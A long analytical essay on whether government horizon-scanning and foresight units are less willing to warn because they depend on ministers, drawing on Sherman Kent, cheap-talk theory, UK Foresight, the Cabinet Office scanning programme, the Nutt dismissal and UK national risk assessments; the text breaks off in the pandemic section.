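# Horizon-scanning units inside governments and their willingness to warn

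## What it means for a unit inside government to warn

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of threats, opportunities and change. Governments use it to notice dangers such as new diseases, failing harvests or unfamiliar weapons while there is still time to prepare. It is usually part of strategic foresight, the wider practice of using scanning, scenarios and trend analysis to explore possible futures and inform decisions. Many governments keep permanent staff for this work in a prime minister's office, a ministry or a scientific agency. Since 2023, several have also set up institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The people in these units may have to warn the same officials they depend on for money, jobs and often permission to publish. People have long disagreed about whether that dependence makes the units warn less, and the two sides have rarely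 used the same kind of evidence.

Horizon scanning is common. *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that advises its members on policy, draws on 129 international exercises between 2020 and 2025. Scanning normally comes first. In the method set out in the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, staff look for weak signals (early, ambiguous hints of change) in sources such as patents and crowd forecasts, then use structured exercises to work out how a risk might unfold. The Day Review, the British civil service's inquiry into its own scanning, adds that the search should look beyond the current parliament. None of this is prediction, and a team can publish a dozen plausible scenarios without warning anyone.

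A unit is embedded when the executive it advises controls its budget, staff, work programme or publications. Embedding is therefore a matter of degree. According to the OECD's *A framework for rethinking institutional set-ups for anticipatory innovation* (2025), Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has sat in the Prime Minister's Office since 2015, and Malta's education ministry set up its own foresight unit in 2024. Sitra, a Finnish futures fund, answers to Parliament instead. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner whose existence, duties and powers are set by law, so a minister alone cannot remove the office. It is still not fully separate from the executive, because Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, as the OECD notes.

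### Four stages of a warning

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, told trainee analysts in the early 1970s that a warning is complete only when the "Warner" has warned and the "Warnee" has heard, believed and acted. Jack Davis, in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (2003), reconstructed the argument from Kent's handwritten lecture notes. Kent's first step includes several others, and it helps to separate them for units that need permission to publish. Before anyone can act on a warning, someone has to see the danger, state it plainly, and get the statement out to people who can use it.

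Embedding a unit in government can help at one of these stages and hurt at the next. At the seeing stage, the unit may read secret reports and departmental data that no university will get, but it may also absorb its sponsor's assumptions. Kent's example was an American estimate of September 1962, which judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The analysts believed it, and so did the President's leading experts on the Soviet Union. Nobody suppressed a warning, because hardly anyone had one to give except the CIA's director, John McCone, who was away at the time.

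To warn, a unit must also state the danger clearly. Kent thought officials "will not be warned by a hint", so a danger that appears as one bullet point among thirty may as well be missing. A unit self-censors when it softens or omits a warning without being told to. Suppression occurs when someone with authority over the unit blocks, delays or edits the warning, whether during drafting or at release. Warnings also differ in who receives them. A unit in a prime minister's office may be completely frank in a private memo that parliament may never learn exists. Whether such a unit counts as candid depends on whether one is judging its private warnings or its public ones.

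The last stage is acting. Kent required only that the official call colleagues together to discuss the threat. A stricter test is uptake, a traceable change in a decision, budget, law or plan that results from the unit's work. Failure at this stage is common and can happen even when the unit has warned clearly. In *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study commissioned by the UK Government Office for Science, the School of International Futures looked at eight countries. Its interviewees and workshop participants said that many foresight exercises had identified pandemics as a key issue before COVID-19, but that governments had failed to act on the issue or keep attending to it.

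Foresight practitioners call this last failure the "impact gap". In *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight* (2023), a working paper for the OECD, Monteiro and Dal Borgo describe it as a gap between foresight expertise and its use in policy. They attribute it to short-termism, administrative silos, scarce skills and reports that arrive too late to matter. In Ireland, officials saw foresight as a "side of the desk activity". The explanation is persuasive as far as it goes, but they take for granted that the reports were frank. A unit's willingness to warn is its readiness, given what it knows, to state an unwelcome danger plainly to those who can act or to the public. This is separate from influence, and a unit can have either without the other.

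### How dependence could silence a unit

The least visible way for a sponsor to influence a unit is to choose its topics. A sponsor who sets the work programme can keep a subject from being studied, and then has no findings on it to suppress. Funding can have some of the same effect. In 2015 and 2016 the Finnish state moved more than €60 million from the budgets of its research institutes to competitive funding, most of it to a council that chooses its themes each year under closer political steering. Saikkonen and Väliverronen (2022), in *The trickle-down of political and economic control*, treat this as part of a longer growth in political control over what government scientists study and say.

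Saikkonen and Väliverronen give the best detailed account of how fear for a budget leads researchers to stay silent. They interviewed ten environmental scientists with experience of Finnish government research. In one account, a manager stopped a group of researchers from sending a letter to a newspaper, and the researchers learned only later that the manager feared for some of the institute's funding. In another, a professor recalled managers announcing likely staff cuts once or twice a year, at a time when politicians were pressing for "the right politics of forestry". Staff came to feel it best that "everybody stay in line". Nobody ordered them to keep quiet, but they worked out for themselves that a critical statement might put their colleagues' jobs at risk. Because Saikkonen and Väliverronen chose people who had faced attempts at suppression, the interviews explain how suppression happens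 but can't show how often.

Clearance of texts is easier to count, though the best available count has the same weakness. Driscoll, Garrard and colleagues (2020), in *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences*, surveyed 220 Australian ecologists, conservation scientists and policy staff. The survey defined "undue modification" as substantive changes that downplay, mask or mislead about environmental harm. Among government respondents, 34% reported undue modification and 52% said they had been barred from speaking publicly about their research, compared with 5% and 9% in universities. Respondents volunteered, and people with a grievance volunteer more readily, so these figures don't measure how common either practice is among Australian scientists. Self-selection could explain the gap between the sectors only if aggrieved civil servants were much more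 likely than aggrieved academics to respond.

In that survey, employers altered internal communications about as often as media work, and far more often than journal articles. One respondent wrote that "Ministers are not receiving full information and advice", because advisers had massaged it before it reached them. If that is typical, we cannot assume that private warnings to ministers are frank.

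Career pressure is harder to see than clearance. A civil servant who embarrasses a minister may face no immediate consequence but miss a promotion three years later, with no document to connect the two. Secrecy can also prevent warnings, because a unit usually gains access to classified material by accepting limits on what it may publish. The access helps its staff see a danger, but the limits can stop them from telling anyone outside about it and keep outsiders from noticing their silence.

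The bluntest way for a government to control such a unit is to close it. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, whose main task was to write a long-range forecast called *Global Trends* every four years. One reason her office (ODNI) gave, in its *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation, was that a draft of the 2025 edition violated professional standards and pushed a political agenda at odds with everything the President wanted in national security. The Californian broadcaster KION pointed out that the office offered no evidence for this. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told The New York Times that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

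Cutting staff is a second possible motive for the closure, which was part of a reorganisation that was to shrink the office from nearly 2,000 people in February to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Without the draft, outsiders also can't judge whether the analysis was poor. The complaint about priorities is different, because many warnings conflict with current priorities. The case is evidence against self-censorship within the group itself, since by the office's own account its staff had put unwelcome things in writing, and the process stopped only at release. Staff in other units probably concluded that writing such warnings was risky, though this is a guess.

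Capture, a slower process, can make all these levers unnecessary. A captured unit serves the interests of its sponsor, or of the industry it studies, instead of its stated purpose, so it produces few warnings to suppress.

Researchers outside government also face pressure. In the Australian survey, 30% of industry respondents reported undue modification, nearly the government rate, and one academic described a university that disliked a proposed article on mining because a mining company funded the university. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) collects cases in which universities, journals and professional societies blocked research or threatened careers. An embedded unit should therefore be compared with an outside body that has its own funders and its own worries about speaking out.

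### The case for closeness

The argument over how far analysts should be from policymakers started in American intelligence, and Kent's side of it grew out of a bad experience. In 1945 the State Department took over the wartime research branch in which he had served, then scattered its scholars among the policy bureaus, under the assistant secretaries. Kent resigned. In his 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, he recommended keeping analysts administratively separate from the officials they serve, while trying every means to get guidance from those officials. Davis explains in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that Kent thought good administration could partly fix most of the problems of working for a policy boss, such as trivial errands and slipping research standards, but saw no solution to analysts bending their work towards the boss's wishes and fears. Yet Kent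 also conceded in his book that being too far from policy was the greater danger.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the Latin American branch of the CIA's research office, reviewed the book that year and thought the whole conception wrong. He complained that Kent's analysts treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" that they had only to read out. Kendall wanted them to name the factors that would decide an event and show how American action could influence each one. They should explain what General de Gaulle's chances of taking power depended on, for example, rather than predict that he would do so within six months. A warning written this way would show a busy official how to respond to a problem as well as that it existed. But analysts can write one only if they work closely enough with the official to know what the official can do and how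 domestic politics limit it.

In office Kent came to favour distance from policymakers, and told a colleague that analysts who spent time with them would "begin to serve power rather than truth". Robert Gates, who led the CIA's analysts from 1982 to 1986, took a view closer to Kendall's and wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers". Experienced analysts on a course that Davis taught invoked Kent's name to resist Gates. Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, reopened the debate on the ground that American intelligence still treats Kent's teaching as close to sacred.

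In retirement, Kent blamed the problems of warning on the distance between analysts and officials. Analysts dread having missed something, so they overwarn. Officials know this and discount what they hear. Each false alarm further lowers the analysts' credibility, and an analyst who then goes quiet and misses a real event may lose it for good. Kent recommended fewer alarms, less callousness and "more talk between the two". Davis went further and proposed that officials and analysts jointly choose which dangers to watch and which signposts would count as trouble, so that officials would have a stake in the alarm when it came.

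Closeness also helps with timing. In the OECD's "built-in" model, ministries keep their own foresight staff and use them in daily policy work. It is the only model the OECD credits with allowing a fast response across government in a crisis. In the same chapter, the OECD says foresight groups need "a reasonable degree of independence" to challenge official assumptions, but it doesn't specify how much is reasonable. Monteiro and Dal Borgo call this tension the "proximity dilemma" and advise keeping a balance, which is sensible but hard to apply.

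All this is practitioners' judgement, and most of it concerns foreign threats, which limits how far it can be generalised. A Soviet move in Hungary was not evidence that an American official had done a bad job. But a domestic foresight unit often has to warn about a danger that its own minister's policy has caused or neglected, and the minister may then be very reluctant to talk with the unit more.

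Economic theory gives the case for closeness a firmer basis. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who informs a decision-maker with somewhat different aims. Economists call this exchange "cheap talk" because the adviser can say anything without direct penalty. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser in effect sorts the possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in.

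A small example shows why. Suppose a danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, all levels equally likely, and the minister wants a response that matches it. The unit always wants a response 0.1 stronger, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. If the minister took exact figures at face value, the unit would inflate them, and the minister would learn to mark them down. At best, the unit can credibly use two words, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The minister responds with the average of each band, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of 0.3, the unit wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between those two, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word. If the disagreement shrinks to 0.05, the unit can credibly use three words, but at 0.25 nothing it says is informative. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture explains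 that shared interests allow full disclosure, while directly opposed interests allow only "babbling", or messages that carry no information.

An adviser who shares the minister's aims can tell the minister more, but as an argument for embedding a unit in government this has two problems. First, a unit that moves closer to the minister may move away from the public, which is also its audience. Second, the argument assumes that advisers face no penalty for what they say, whereas an embedded unit's staff can lose money, access or their jobs for giving a warning.

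### A worked example

A simple sum shows how these forces combine. The numbers are illustrative and measure nothing. A unit gives a danger the probability *p*. If it warns, the chance that anyone heeds it is *h*, and a heeded warning averts a loss of *B* when the danger is real. Warning costs the unit *c* in any event, plus a penalty *f* if the alarm proves false. The unit warns when

*p·h·B* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

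or, rearranged, when *p* exceeds (*c* + *f*) / (*h·B* + *f*). With *B* set at 100 throughout:

| Unit | *h* | *c* | *f* | Warns when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside government | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Inside, sponsor punishes false alarms | 0.4 | 4 | 16 | 0.36 |
| Inside, sponsor tolerates them | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 0.14 |

A unit inside government is four times as likely to be heard as an outsider, which makes warning more worthwhile. With a harsh sponsor, the penalties outweigh that advantage, and the unit stays silent about dangers that an outsider would announce. With a tolerant sponsor, it warns sooner than an outsider would. The theory does not establish which case is more common.

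Kent's analysts most feared a disaster they had not mentioned. If the harshly treated unit also faces a penalty of 20 for staying silent about a danger that then arrives, its threshold for warning falls from 0.36 to 0.26. A penalty of 54 lowers the threshold to the outsider's level. Inquiries after disasters may therefore make units more candid, provided they investigate who kept quiet as well as who failed to act.

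If dangers of every probability are equally common, the reluctant inside unit averts an average loss of about 17 per danger and the outspoken outsider about 5, because officials heed the insider so much more. A government that cares only about averting losses could therefore sensibly prefer the insider, even though it warns less. That preference would not make sense for a parliament or a public that has to judge the government, because it would not hear about the dangers on which the insider keeps quiet.

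### Why silence is hard to observe

If theory leaves the direction open, we have to settle it with evidence, but there is little evidence about warnings that were withheld. A warning dropped from a draft leaves a trace only if the draft survives, and one that nobody wrote down leaves none. Published reports have passed every filter, so a unit that publishes many frank reports may still have kept quiet about a good deal else. The sample is also skewed because studies of successful foresight tend to cover units that still exist and miss those that were abolished.

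Evaluations do little to fill this gap. The School of International Futures found limited evidence even on the impact of foresight, and its interviewees thought it much harder to trace a policy change to a particular piece of work than to see the value of the work in general. Monteiro and Dal Borgo list the underuse of evaluation among the field's weaknesses. When evaluations are done, they mostly measure uptake, which can reward the wrong thing because a unit that recommends what ministers already plan to do will score very well.

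A documented difference between what a unit knew and what it released would be strong evidence that its willingness to warn had eroded. An example would be a private assessment, later leaked or disclosed, that is plainly graver than the published one. A change in tone soon after a change in who controls the budget or signs off the text would also count, if the danger itself had not changed. So would a topic that staff repeatedly proposed and managers kept off the programme. Forecasts that repeatedly miss in the direction that suits the sponsor would be better evidence still, because they can be scored, but only budget forecasting has enough of them.

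The best evidence that an embedded unit is willing to warn would be a case in which it published something its minister plainly did not want and kept its staff and money afterwards. Drafts published with their meaning intact would also help, as would cases in which insiders warned earlier or more bluntly than outside experts with the same information. A failure to warn is weak evidence either way unless the unit is known to have seen the danger. A softened draft is also weak evidence unless the reason for the change is known, because editors also remove claims that are wrong.

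## The UK Government Office for Science and the Cabinet Office scanning programme

Britain has run a national programme called Foresight since 1994, so it has a longer record than most countries to search for reports that ministers did not want. Foresight began with panels of industrialists and academics who looked for technologies that might make the country richer. In 2002 it turned to long studies of single subjects, such as flooding and obesity. Its public collection now holds more than 30 reports, according to *Foresight projects* from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which runs the programme. The head of GO-Science is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, usually an academic who joins the civil service for a few years.

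GO-Science is an embedded unit because it sits inside a ministry and is staffed by civil servants. In 2011 it belonged to the business department, but its head, John Beddington, reported directly to the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to GO-Science's *Foresight annual review 2011*. By 2014 the government was saying that his successor, Mark Walport, reported to the Cabinet Secretary, the Prime Minister's most senior official, though this may be only a difference in wording.

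### The Day Review

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other ministries, used to have its own scanning team, which focused on security. Ross (2013), in *Civil servants have built a telescope*, found it ironic that the government had scrapped this team in 2010 and had to rebuild the function within three years. Jeremy Heywood, who became Cabinet Secretary in 2012, thought one of the Cabinet Office's weakest points was its knowledge of what future-oriented work was under way. He asked Jon Day, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, to review all of this work. Day reported at the end of 2012. The government declassified his review in January 2013 and accepted all of it, as Chambers (2013) reported in *New structure to help plan for long term*.

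Day had expected to find too few trained people but found plenty. He was troubled that their work reached nobody. He told MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013) that much of the scanning was "self-initiated", had no particular customer, and ended with a document that its writers threw "over the wall" to policy staff. The Ministry of Defence published a highly regarded survey of global trends, he said, but most of the rest of government did not know it existed. A senior academic had told him that governments had tried to revive this kind of work nine or ten times since the 1950s and had failed every time.

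This is a convincing account of poor uptake. But staff who choose their own subjects can choose one that nobody senior wants, and Day's remedy was to have senior people commission the work. He did, however, reject a single large unit, partly because it might produce "groupthink", and left the research with existing teams in the departments.

Two committees of officials oversaw those teams. Heywood chaired one, a group of 10 or 12 permanent secretaries (the officials who run each ministry) that commissioned most of the work. Day chaired the other, a group of directors one level down. Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Commons Public Administration Select Committee, asked Chambers why the programme should answer to the Cabinet Secretary and not to the cabinet as a whole. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), Oliver Letwin, the responsible minister,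 put the central staff at about two full-time posts, compared with about 20 people working on Foresight.

Heywood said at the same hearing that one of the first five subjects, emerging technologies, was chosen because Francis Maude, then the minister taking most interest, wanted it. The other four came more or less out of a discussion among the permanent secretaries: emerging economies, demand for natural resources, demographic change, and the social attitudes of young people. None of the subjects concerned whether something the government was then doing might end badly. Letwin said the exercise was "mainly about opportunities", because other bodies already handled risk, among them the National Security Council and the officials who compile the National Risk Register. It would be unfair to read the lack of alarming papers as self-censorship, since the men in charge had mostly asked for something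 else.

### Who saw the papers

Groups of officials from interested departments wrote papers of five or six pages for Heywood's committee. Ministers were meant to hear about the results afterwards, in writing and in conversation, but Day told the Public Administration Select Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2014) that there was "not always a mechanism" for getting such material to them.

The programme's first papers came out on 18 December 2014, 17 months after its formal launch in July 2013. In December 2013 Day told MPs that the presumption was in favour of publication, that one exercise was complete, and that he hoped to publish it as soon as possible in 2014. In January 2014 Letwin promised to release evidence "right away" as it reached Heywood's committee, and to go "beyond mere transparency". In July 2014 the government said it would publish later that year.

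The programme did not publish its papers in full. In *Horizon Scanning* (2014), a Cabinet Office blog post announcing the release, the programme's staff explained that they had removed the policy recommendations and held back papers that were "overwhelmingly sensitive" or mostly about policy. Letwin had distinguished in advance between evidence and scenarios, which should be public, and departments' plans for responding to them, which might not be. His reasons were respectable, since the government may not want foreign states or companies to know its plans. But this also kept back the material an outsider would most want to see. A reader of the published paper on scarce resources could learn what officials expected to happen but could not compare their advice with what ministers then did. If any of the withheld papers contained a warning, withholding it was suppression in the sense used here,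 possibly with good cause.

According to the Cabinet Office, the scanning programme's paper on big data led to a cross-government data science programme, and the paper on resources led to a new group on food, water and energy risks. These results were modest, and nobody in government had much reason to resist them.

In December 2014 Kelvin Hopkins, a Labour MP, asked Day whether politicians wanted certain risks played down because of the policies they might imply. Day told the Public Administration Select Committee that in two and a half years nobody had put political pressure on the programme to leave a subject alone. Hopkins asked whether that was because it never suggested anything that clashed with current prejudices. "Quite the opposite", Day answered. He said the programme had deliberately looked beyond the current parliament, which could have caused political trouble but had not. Day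 was a serving official answering in public for a programme he ran, so his denial deserves limited weight. It may still be true, because commissioners can avoid a subject by never choosing it, and ministers seldom mind hearing about problems that are decades away.

### What MPs asked for and what they got

The Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on 4 May 2014. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Andrew Miller, called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views" in the UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014). The new committees consisted entirely of civil servants, the programme had no web page, and no minister was clearly in charge. Foresight, which the MPs admired, played only a marginal part in the programme.

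The MPs wanted the committees to include outsiders, publish their minutes, and keep material confidential only as an exception. They also wanted GO-Science to move from the business department to the Cabinet Office. They thought Foresight's reports were excellent but had too little influence because GO-Science was too far from the centre of government. Heywood had told them that some Foresight reports were "brilliant pieces of work" but that not all had made a huge difference to how the government thought.

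The MPs wanted a unit closer to power and easier for outsiders to watch. Closeness should help uptake, and publicity makes it harder to bury an awkward finding. The government partly met the request for closeness. In its reply, printed in July in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014), it said that it had merged the Cabinet Office's scanning staff with those of GO-Science in March, and that Walport now co-chaired Day's committee. It saw no compelling reason to move GO-Science itself. It promised a web page and more contact with outside experts, but refused to publish minutes because it said early and speculative discussion has to "happen freely".

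That argument has some merit, because officials who expect to see their tentative worries in a newspaper will stop voicing them. But the Council for Science and Technology, which GO-Science also supports, publishes the minutes of its quarterly meetings and its advice to the Prime Minister, so the government does not treat secrecy as a condition of all frank advice. Research Professional News reported that in November Miller was still accusing ministers of "serious weakness" over both openness and outside membership.

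In March 2015, Jenkin's committee judged the merged team far too small to pull together what the departments knew. The team had five people, against about 25 in its Canadian equivalent, according to the UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash* (2015), which also reports the committee's judgement. The MPs also wanted civil servants to give ministers a "frank and honest assessment" of what their decisions would do to the government's long-term aims, as quoted in Civil Service World's *Whitehall should do more plan long term MPs say*. They mainly criticised the Treasury, for not preparing for another financial crisis. A Treasury spokesperson replied that the MPs had taken "no account of the relevant facts". A team of five civil servants would find such a reply harder to dismiss than a select committee would, because its members may one day want a job at the Treasury.

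The programme was still running under the Cabinet Secretary in January 2016, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016). Its old web page, *Horizon Scanning Programme team*, now carries the sentence "This team no longer exists", without a date or a reason. Heywood had told MPs in 2014 that if the work proved too theoretical "we will quietly pack up and move on", and the programme does seem to have closed quietly. Nothing in the public record suggests that the government closed it for saying something unwelcome, and it had published little that anyone could have objected to.

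### How Foresight chooses its subjects

Foresight outlived the programme, and it chooses subjects in the open, up to a point. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser decides, after a yearly round of consultation with departments and outside experts. According to the Government Office for Science, five considerations inform the choice:

- whether the project has a clear customer in government;
- whether GO-Science adds something by leading it, for instance because several departments are involved or because science matters to the answer;
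- whether the subject calls for long-term thinking;
- whether the timing is good, for instance because a government strategy is coming that the project could inform;
- whether the project could inform "a significant, identifiable policy outcome".

These are sensible ways to avoid useless work, and Day's findings show why the office might want them. Walport told MPs in 2013 that a study was not worth doing unless somebody wanted the result. But a study of an unwelcome subject can be rejected for that reason. In his editorial, Ross asked readers to imagine an internal team warning in 2005 of a coming credit crunch, and doubted that any government would have overturned its growth model in response. If Foresight staff had proposed a study of household debt and the banks that year under the present criteria, the subject would have qualified as long-term, but the proposal would have failed on customer,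 timing and impact. The obvious customer was the Treasury, whose own policy was in question. No strategy on the subject was due, and without the Treasury's cooperation nobody could have pointed to a likely policy outcome. The office would have correctly judged that the report would be useless, because the one department able to use it did not want it.

Several things limit the damage. The criteria inform the decision but do not bind the chief adviser who makes it, a scientist with a reputation outside government. A department that dislikes a subject can't veto it if another department will act as customer. The Government Office for Science also used less restrictive tests earlier, for its work as a whole in 2016–17: the outcomes at stake had to be important, science had to be a significant factor, and the work had to be something nobody else could do, but no willing customer was required.

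The criteria probably exclude far more useless projects than unwelcome ones. Unwelcome projects are most at risk when their only possible customer is the department at fault. A list of rejected proposals, with reasons, would show how often that happens, but the office's public page covers only the criteria and the projects that went ahead.

### Two reports and what became of them

*Future Flooding*, published in 2004, is the Foresight report with the clearest effect on policy. It combined four scenarios for British society with different rates of climate change. Although Foresight was a unit inside the government responsible for flood defences, the report stated plainly that annual damage would rise from about £1 billion to between £1.5 billion and £21 billion by the 2080s if flood policy stayed as it was.

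In its written evidence to the 2013–14 inquiry, HM Government said the report had significantly influenced three documents: *Making Space for Water*, the 20-year flood strategy of 2005; the Pitt Review of 2008; and the plan for the Thames estuary completed in 2012. The link to the 2005 strategy is the clearest, because the strategy appeared within about a year of the report. The Pitt Review was an inquiry into the floods of summer 2007, and those floods surely did more than any forecast to produce the Flood and Water Management Act 2010. The report's effect on funding was less lasting, because the coalition government cut capital spending on flood defences in its first spending review.

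Letwin also cited the Thames Barrier to MPs as an example of successful foresight, but it opened in 1984, ten years before the Foresight programme began. Claims that governments make about the influence of their own foresight need this kind of checking. That includes the list in the written evidence, which consists almost entirely of successes.

The 2007 obesity report, *Tackling Obesities*, appears on that list with an "enduring impact". It projected that, on current trends, about 60% of men and half of women in Britain would be obese by 2050. It also argued that people were gaining weight mainly because of their surroundings, from cheap energy-dense food to towns built for cars, so telling them to eat less would not be enough. Ministers took up the projection but much less of the argument. A cross-government strategy followed in 2008, then a 2011 plan that drew on the report's models and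 set an ambition of a downward trend in excess weight by 2020. The 2011 plan relied heavily on voluntary pledges from food companies, and the first strong measure, a levy on sugary drinks, arrived only in 2018. Adult obesity in England rose from about 24% in 2007 to 28% in 2019. The share of children in their last year of primary school who were overweight or obese rose from about 33% in 2010–11 to 35% in 2019–20.

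The obesity report did about as well as the flooding report at getting mentioned in strategies, but it did badly at producing the decisions its analysis pointed to. In both cases the unit saw the danger, stated it plainly and published it. The subjects partly explain the difference in what followed. One ministry held most of the flood budget and knew what to build with it, whereas responsibility for obesity was split among half a dozen ministries and the problem implicated a large industry. Neither report required a minister to admit a mistake, so both were fairly easy tests of candour.

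### The 2021 review of the Council for Science and Technology

GO-Science has studied uptake more carefully once, in *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2021). The Council is a committee of 19 eminent scientists and engineers. The Prime Minister appoints some of them, and others sit because of other posts they hold. The Council advises the Prime Minister by letter, and both the letters and the replies are public. Nobody had formally reviewed it since 2013. GO-Science was reviewing a body it works with closely, since it provides the Council's staff and the chief scientific adviser co-chairs it.

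The reviewer compared cases, looking for what differed between advice that ministers followed and advice that they did not. Eight letters from 2016 to 2018 made recommendations to government. From these the reviewer chose three, one from each year, preferring letters with specific recommendations and a spread of apparent success:

| Letter | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reforming the governance of technological innovation | 2018 | Government carried out every recommendation, and credited the Council |
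| Harnessing technology to meet increasing care needs | 2017 | Government carried out three recommendations of four |
| Improving entrepreneurship education | 2016 | Mixed: some carried out, some partly, some not at all |

The reviewer recorded and transcribed interviews with 24 people, including Council members, GO-Science staff, and officials responsible for carrying out the advice, and sorted the answers by theme. Eight factors separated the recommendations that led to action from those that did not: resources, vision, horizon scanning, trust-building, how specific a recommendation was, how easily officials could act on it, whether the Council followed it up, and whether someone in government was responsible for carrying it out. Participants thought that making the letters more visible and being more open about whom the Council had consulted would also have helped. The Council had not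 taken either step in any of the cases.

Three letters are too few to show which of the eight factors mattered most, and the participants were explaining events from three to five years earlier. The reviewer offered the factors only as an aid to interpreting the record.

The review provides no evidence about candour because the reviewer chose cases that vary in success but not in how unwelcome the advice was. None of the three letters told a prime minister that one of their own policies was dangerous, and the sample could not have included a letter that the Council softened before sending or decided not to write. Some of the factors could even reward timidity, since a council that avoids awkward subjects may well find it easier to build trust, and a recommendation that requires little is easy to act on. A future review could correct for this by asking participants what the Council considered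 saying but left out.

### David Nutt and the rules on scientific advice

The best-known British adviser to lose a post for speaking out is David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who was not a civil servant. He chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a statutory body under a 1971 act. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis to a more serious legal class against the Council's advice. Nutt criticised the decision in a lecture that summer, published in October, and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, dismissed him within days of publication. Johnson argued that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other members of the Council resigned over the next fortnight.

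Ministers had already heard and rejected the advice, as they were entitled to do. Nutt lost his post for repeating it in public. The law protected the Council's existence, and the Council carried on, but its chair had no such protection. The next chair would almost certainly have understood that repeating rejected advice in public could lead to dismissal.

Scientists protested, and in March 2010 the government published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. Under these principles, advisers should be free from political interference. They may publish their research and explain their advice in public even when it conflicts with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. In return, they should respect the government's right to decide and make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should take the principles into account, but the principles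 have no legal force. They would have given Nutt a strong argument, but they do not prevent a home secretary from replacing the chair.

The principles apply to members of scientific advisory committees and other independent advisers, not to the staff of a scanning unit. They expressly exclude departmental chief scientific advisers and other civil servants who give scientific or analytical advice, on the ground that other codes govern them. An outside professor who advises a Foresight project probably has this protection, but the official drafting the report does not. That official works under the Civil Service Code, which forbids officials to ignore inconvenient facts when they advise ministers or to disclose official information without authority. The Code therefore supports sending the minister a frank warning, but offers the official no help if the minister ignores it.

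*Written evidence from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science* (2014) says that in three other fields, the economy, demographics and climate, Britain had set up agencies with "operational independence" so that the public could have confidence in their advice. One was the budget forecaster, which the law requires to act objectively and impartially. The document lists the Horizon Scanning Programme separately, as support from the centre of government.

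### The office in 2026

GO-Science moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023. Its foresight staff still run Foresight projects, but much of what they now offer is help for other officials. GO-Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* describes training courses, a toolkit, a monthly introductory session, and networks for civil servants who do this work in their own departments. GO-Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) still uses Day's definition of horizon scanning.

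The Cabinet Office again has a foresight team, in its Joint Data and Analysis Centre, which works with GO-Science on subjects that cross departments. Scanning of new technologies, the first subject a minister asked for in 2013, also continues. GO-Science is building a web application to hold its data and analysis on these technologies, with access for civil servants.

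## UK national risk assessments: pandemics and ecosystem collapse

When Oliver Letwin told MPs that others handled risk, he meant officials in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the part of the Cabinet Office that prepared the country for major emergencies. From 2005 they compiled the National Risk Assessment, a classified list of emergencies that might hit Britain within five years. A second classified list, begun in 2010, covered threats to national security over the next 20 years. The Secretariat merged the two in 2019 into the National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 the government has also published a version for the public, the National Risk Register.

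Much of what outsiders know about the classified lists comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could compel officials to hand over documents and testify on oath. The Inquiry's chair, retired judge Heather Hallett (2024), described in its first report, *Module 1*, how officials made the lists and where they went wrong.

### How a risk gets its score

Each risk belongs to a government department, whose initials appear on the entry. Pandemic influenza in the 2019 edition, for example, is R95-DHSC, for the Department of Health and Social Care. Similar risks share a single scenario, the "reasonable worst case", which is supposed to be very bad but still plausible. Officials estimate how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do, including how many people would die. They leave out anything too improbable, which in 2014 and 2016 meant anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of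 happening in the next five years. Departments and local emergency services then plan for the scenarios that remain.

The scenario is a planning tool, but people easily mistake it for a forecast. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, raised this worry in 2010. The method also gives the department that owns a risk a conflict of interest, because the department helps decide how bad the risk could get and is also responsible for having a plan to match. If it has no plan for a large outbreak, it can avoid some embarrassment by favouring a small scenario.

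### Influenza and everything else

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing Britain. When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018, his first briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. The national risk assessments included only one other scenario for human infectious disease, an outbreak of a new infection other than influenza.

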